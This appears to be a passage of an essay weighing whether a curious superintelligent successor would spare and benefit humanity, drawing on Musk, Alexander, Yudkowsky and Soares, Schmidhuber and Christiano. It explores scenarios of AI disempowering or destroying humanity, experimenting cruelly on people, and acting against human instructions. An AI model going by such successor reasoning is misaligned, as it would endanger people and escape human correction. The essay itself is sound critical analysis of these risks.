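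Other readers worried that, after the race, owners of settled stars might have to devote all their resources to defence if attackers could take the stars. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would help defenders, and that a threatened civilisation could quickly use up its energy on computing. A civilisation that wanted to learn as much as possible would lose a great deal by doing so, because it could do far more computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool.

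Shulman's strategy would preserve whatever values the competitors started with. An AI that values cheesecake could expand to the edge of the reachable universe before making any, just as an AI that values knowledge could expand before starting its studies. If he is right, competition neither removes curiosity from the future nor adds it.

### Stopping the selection

Competing civilisations might also agree to stop competing. Hanson later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of strategies and goals among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes cooperate within a body, and animals within a tribe, but over larger distances both compete for scarce resources with little coordination.

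Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. He names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each society could ignore its competitors. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding when the ones before it fail, and competition decides the outcome when all three fail, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent (0.5³).

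Assadi argues that people who think competition mattered mostly in the past may be misled by how fast technology now changes. A practice that would win at one level of technology doesn't have time to displace the others before the next level arrives. This makes Goetz's fast-changing world seem more favorable to curiosity, for a reason he did not give. Besides rewarding useful learning, fast change interrupts the selection that would remove useless learning. Both effects disappear if technology eventually stops changing, which is the condition of the mature superintelligences whose curiosity is in question.

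Selection also requires variation, and AIs might keep their values from varying. *Lock-in* is the idea that advanced AI could make a society stable for an extremely long time, even billions of years. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's argument about the importance of this century, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman made a much fuller case in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which argues that AIs could preserve detailed values and keep institutions working towards them for millions of years or more.

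Assadi gives several reasons why AIs' values might be more stable than ours. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AIs need not age. Digital copies with error correction could store complicated values more faithfully than books do. If an AI's goals drifted anyway, others could reset it to an earlier state.

A curious AI that copies itself accurately may still be outgrown by one that copies itself just as accurately but cares only about expansion. Lock-in ends selection only if every powerful lineage has the same values, or if some authority can hold back the faster-growing ones. A single locked-in civilisation whose founders gave it no love of knowledge would also lack the one pressure to learn that Goetz was counting on, because it would have no competitors.

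## What a curious successor would find interesting

Many people who hope for a successor that values learning for its own sake expect it to look after humanity because people are worth studying. They also expect its discoveries to make the future worthwhile. Both expectations could prove wrong even if the successor stayed curious indefinitely and held its own against rivals that devoted fewer resources to learning.

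### Musk's bet on humanity

In a talk about his new company, xAI, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He argued that a superintelligence would find a world with humanity much more interesting than one without it, since we are probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

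In his 2026 interview with Patel, Musk argued that a mind has to exist to understand the universe, so an AI that wants to understand it will want intelligence to spread. It will also want to know where humanity is heading. He said killing everyone would gain the AI very little, because it could make only slightly more robots, all identical, and would lose the information that humanity contains. He called these outcomes probable, not certain, and said he did not expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

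The best part of the argument is that an AI would lose very little by sparing us. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber says the rest of the solar system has two billion times as much sunlight available as reaches the Earth. An AI that could collect all of it would give up only a two-billionth of its energy by leaving the Earth alone. Finding people slightly more interesting than whatever else it could do with the Earth would be reason enough to do so, even if it did not love humanity.

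Patel asked Musk whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms, and suggested that an AI might turn us into something more interesting. When Musk answered that identical robots would be dull, Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection, and adds that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives. An AI that wanted the most interesting universe possible would compare us with everything it could build.

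Humanity could still keep a place if the AI wanted variety as the agent with the square roots did. Suppose its interest in each kind of creature grows with the square root of the energy it gives that kind, and it finds every creature it designs ten times as interesting as people. It then does best by giving each designed kind 100 times as much energy as humanity. If it can think of a million kinds, humanity still gets 20 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. With a billion kinds, humanity gets a fiftieth of Earth's sunlight, and with a trillion, a fifty-thousandth. So Musk's conclusion depends on how many interesting alternatives a superintelligence could invent, which is probably a great many.

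### Specimens and relics

An AI that kept people because they were interesting might not keep them in a way they would like. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander sympathised with Musk's reluctance to program one group's morality into an AI, but argued that Musk's plan for a curious AI would be bad if it worked. He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering people more interesting than happy ones, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group for the other half.

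Alexander also doubts that studying a free society would be efficient. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity if that took fewer resources. He expects the AI would eventually lose interest in minds like ours and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

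A defender of Musk could reply that nobody can find out how a free civilisation will develop without leaving one free. But an AI might be able to find out by simulating one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 160 billion watts, roughly a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A computer as efficient as a brain could run a copy of everybody's mind on that much power, plus some more to simulate their surroundings. The AI could also run the same civilisation many times with small changes, and would learn much more from that than from watching the original once.

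In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they add that an AI with a taste for fascinating minds could build better ones, and that if it did settle on something like humans, the result would probably be horrible. An AI that cared about its own history might preserve our brains in amber or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged.

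In the most plausible story Yudkowsky and Soares can think of in which humans go on living, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived, its probes meet distant aliens, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy ending.

Musk offered Patel a gentler comparison. Humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them instead. Curiosity alone does not explain these reserves, since scientists could learn a lot from chimpanzees in laboratories. Reserves exist largely because some people care what happens to chimpanzees or want wild forests to survive. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. But that would give the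 AI a second value besides curiosity, concern for humanity.

Curiosity can also mean very different goals. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, exploring jungles and sending probes to icy moons, because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then be sure of knowing every fact about the empty space that remained. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would make the world more complicated. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something humans would find very boring, like the static on the noisy television.

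### Frogs, ants and people

Schmidhuber, who has long worked on artificial curiosity, expects AIs' fascination with people to fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would at first be extremely interested in life and civilisation, but in the long run much more interested in one another. He told BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands".

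Schmidhuber has sometimes sounded warmer, saying in 2024 that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they had emerged from human civilisation. According to an episode description in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he argues that this fascination would motivate them to protect life, though they would be more interested in other AIs.

His theory of compression progress supports the cooler prediction. Human history so far is a fixed record, so an agent can earn only a limited reward for understanding it, and could do much of that work from archives after the last human had died. Living people keep adding to the record, but they are worth watching only while their behavior reveals new regularities. Another wedding or war might, like the hundredth lamp, add details without teaching the agent anything. An agent that judged its prospects by recent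 progress would look elsewhere if people went long enough without surprising it. People might keep surprising it, but unpredictable behavior alone would not be enough.

Schmidhuber finds this reassuring and calls it a kind of "protection through lack of interest". He told The Hindu that people are much cleverer than frogs, and there are still lots of frogs. But he admitted that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some that nobody knew existed. Lack of interest in a species also stops protecting it once someone wants to use its habitat.

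He argues that AIs won't want the Earth because nearly all the matter and energy lies elsewhere. That may be true once they have factories among the asteroids, but until then their mines and power stations would have to be on the Earth. An AI that later wanted every available resource could also come back. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up only a two-billionth of the sun's output, but an agent with no interest in humanity would have no reason to do so.

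### Whether we would share its interests

People might also hope for a successor whose discoveries would fascinate them, whether or not it was fascinated by them. But what interests an observer depends on what it already knows and what it can still learn. Here is how three observers might react to the same four records:

| Record | Young child | Mathematician | Mature superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
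| A light that flashes on and off in turn | Interesting | Already understood | Already understood |
| The digits of pi | Looks like noise | Interesting | Already understood |
| A pattern that only a billion-page theory explains | Looks like noise | Looks like noise | Interesting |
| Coin tosses | Noise | Noise | Noise |

Each of the three observers enjoys whatever it can only just learn to understand, yet they have no interests in common. A superintelligence might be fascinated for a single afternoon by the things that fascinate human scientists, then move on to things that no human could follow.

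People enjoy many proofs they could never have found, so a successor willing to explain its discoveries could give humans a great deal to enjoy. But some of those discoveries might have no short explanation. Reading a trillion-step proof at one step per second, without sleeping, would take about 32,000 years.

Mathematics and physics give the hopeful side a better argument, because they are the same for everybody. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in any other, given a translator of some fixed length. So the shortest description of a record is never much longer in one language than in another:

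K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

Here x is any record, K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of its shortest descriptions in the two languages, and c is the length of the translator, which is the same for every record. Suppose c is 10,000 bits. If the law of gravity shortens our description of the planets' observed motions by a million bits, some description in an alien's language must save at least 990,000, so the pattern is not peculiar to our language. But if noticing the pattern in a tune saves a human 300 bits, the theorem does not guarantee that the alien will save anything.

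The theorem therefore suggests that very different minds could recognise the same large regularities in nature. However, it concerns the shortest possible descriptions, which no program can find for every record. It also does not establish whether the two minds would care about what they found, since the paperclip maker would know about gravity even if it cared only about paperclips.

Living in the same universe does little to determine what minds find interesting. All humans live under the same physics and could in principle study the same mathematics, but far more of them follow gossip than number theory. Much of human curiosity is about other people, and if Schmidhuber is right, much of an AI's curiosity would be about other AIs. Humans might still find a successor's society fascinating, even if its research bored them. Biologists have devoted whole careers to ants, though few would want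 to spend a week doing what ants do.

Minds can also vary in how different something must be to count as new. Yudkowsky's aliens, who play one level of a video game forever because the pixels keep changing shade, are an extreme case, but even a small difference in this standard can matter a great deal.

Suppose things vary along ten independent scales, and humans see two things as different only if they are at least a tenth of a scale apart. Humans can then distinguish about 10¹⁰ kinds of thing. An alien that can notice differences one fifth smaller distinguishes about 9 × 10¹⁰ kinds, and if it makes one of each, about nine in ten will look to us like repeats. An alien that needs differences one quarter larger distinguishes about 10⁹ kinds, so it will get bored after making about a ninth of the kinds we could tell apart.

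The alien with the finer standard might do no harm if it had enough resources to make one of everything, because the universe would then contain all the things we count as new, along with some near-copies. But if things vary along 100 scales, even our coarser standard would give 10¹⁰⁰ kinds, more than the alien could ever make, and it would make about five billion things for each one that we would call new. It might spend its galaxies on tiny variations of things we had tired of long ago.

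Yudkowsky's worry is therefore reasonable for complicated things, such as lives and works of art, which can differ in many ways. The laws of physics do not determine how different two afternoons must be for the second to be worth living.

### What its inquiry would be worth

People can value things that bore them. A father who finds chess dull may be glad that his daughter loves it and plays it well, and humans might feel the same about a successor. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explored this possibility in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He set aside the fate of people on Earth and asked whether we would be happy with what an AI did with the rest of the universe. We might be happy because the AI wanted what we want, or because we were glad that it flourished on its own terms.

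Christiano proposed that an AI is a good successor if you would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what humans want. If extinction is worth 0 and the obedient AI's future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9.

This seems to imply that a successor must share most of our values to pass. Such a successor could still be unaligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what some person wants. It could ignore every human instruction and still care about most of the things humans care about.

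Christiano thinks that people who would welcome any AI descendants tend to compare them to children. He says one could as easily compare them to companies, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He thinks both comparisons are crude. The company example is still useful because a company can do excellent research without anyone thinking its profits are good in themselves.

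Some philosophers count knowledge and achievement as good in themselves. On such views, a successor's billion-page theory might be worth more than anything in human science, even if no human ever read it. But most people who hold these views would value a fact that explains a lot over the number of grains of sand on a beach. The aliens with the video game would do very badly by this standard, although they never stop noticing new things.

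Achievement also seems to depend on difficulty. We admire a mathematician who spends ten years on a theorem more than a calculator that multiplies large numbers instantly. If a mature superintelligence proved the same theorem in a millisecond, it might gain as much knowledge but achieve much less. It could still achieve something by working on problems that were hard for it.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls concluded that counting grass is good for this man. If we judge a successor the same way, by whether it gets what it wants, then one that filled a galaxy with grass counters could be flourishing. It would be wasting the galaxy, though, if we judged it by the depth of what it learns. A curious successor would meet both standards only if it was curious about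 subjects with depth.

Many people would add that none of this matters if nobody experiences it. The successor Yudkowsky describes, which makes discoveries without subjective experience, would have no value to a hedonist and perhaps none to most other people. Musk told Patel, without giving an argument, that he thinks understanding requires consciousness. If so, any truly curious successor would be conscious. But an agent that shortens its records satisfies Schmidhuber's definition of curiosity whether or not it feels anything.

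*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether unaligned AIs are any less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. It suggests, partly on the basis of a Twitter poll, that many people expect little value from unaligned AIs because they picture an AI that makes paperclips. The doubt is reasonable, since whether a mind is conscious probably depends more on how it works than on what it wants. But the argument only compares the two kinds of AI, so it gives someone who doubts that any machine is conscious no reason to think either kind is.

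Suppose you think that a curious successor would be as good as an aligned AI if it were conscious, and worthless if it were not. By Christiano's test, you should hand over the world to it only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that it is conscious. This assumes that the aligned AI's future is full of conscious people. If that were equally doubtful, the doubt would lower the value of both options and largely cancel out.

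A critic commenting under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* admitted that none of the considerations made a clear, strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable, but expected that economic production would not be the main reason future beings existed. If so, most minds would exist because some powerful agent wanted them to. A successor that loved people might create billions of them to lead good lives, while one that loved only learning would create minds when it wanted something to study.

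### Curiosity and cruelty

An agent that values only learning has no reason to be kind to whatever it learns from. Given a choice between an experiment on volunteers that yields 5 units of knowledge and an agonising one on captives that yields 6, it will choose the captives. Alexander notes that scientists have kept colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. When human scientists treat their subjects better, it is because they or the people around them also care about the subjects. Rules against cruel experiments are needed because following them means giving up some knowledge.

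Patel raised a related objection when Musk argued that an AI could not discover new physics without being rigorously truth-seeking. Patel said that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had discovered new physics, and that nobody would want such people to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that a scientist stuck in a system will do physics within that system. This rather supports Patel, because being truthful about physics did not stop those scientists from serving a terrible government.

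Shin compares Musk's plan with the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it torments forever for entertainment or revenge. A successor that tormented people only to learn from them would stop once they had nothing more to teach it.

But a curious successor might keep experimenting on people for a long time. Suppose it wants to know how often people give in under some form of torment, which is like finding out how often a biased coin lands heads. After a million subjects it would have learned about 10 bits, and after a trillion about 20. If it had resources to spare and nothing better to investigate, it might torment nearly a trillion more people to learn the second 10 bits. If it used simulated people, the moral question would be whether they were conscious. Alexander does not know whether they would be, and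 says that the AI would not care.

Someone who valued only knowledge would have to call those last 10 bits an improvement, but almost everyone else would say they made the universe much worse. This is a strong reason not to judge a successor's future by how much it discovers, even for people who think discovery is one of the best things in life.

Giving the successor some concern for its subjects might not be enough. Suppose it counts the captives' agony as a loss of 2 units. The cruel experiment is now worth 4, so it chooses the volunteers. But if another cruel experiment yields 50 units, it will be worth 48, and the successor will run it. To rule out such experiments, the successor would need to care much more about suffering, or refuse to torture people however much it could learn.

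Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it was not the only one. He would rather developers first learned to make AIs that follow orders. Musk could then order such an AI to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI that Musk had made curious from the start, but not obedient, might carry on.
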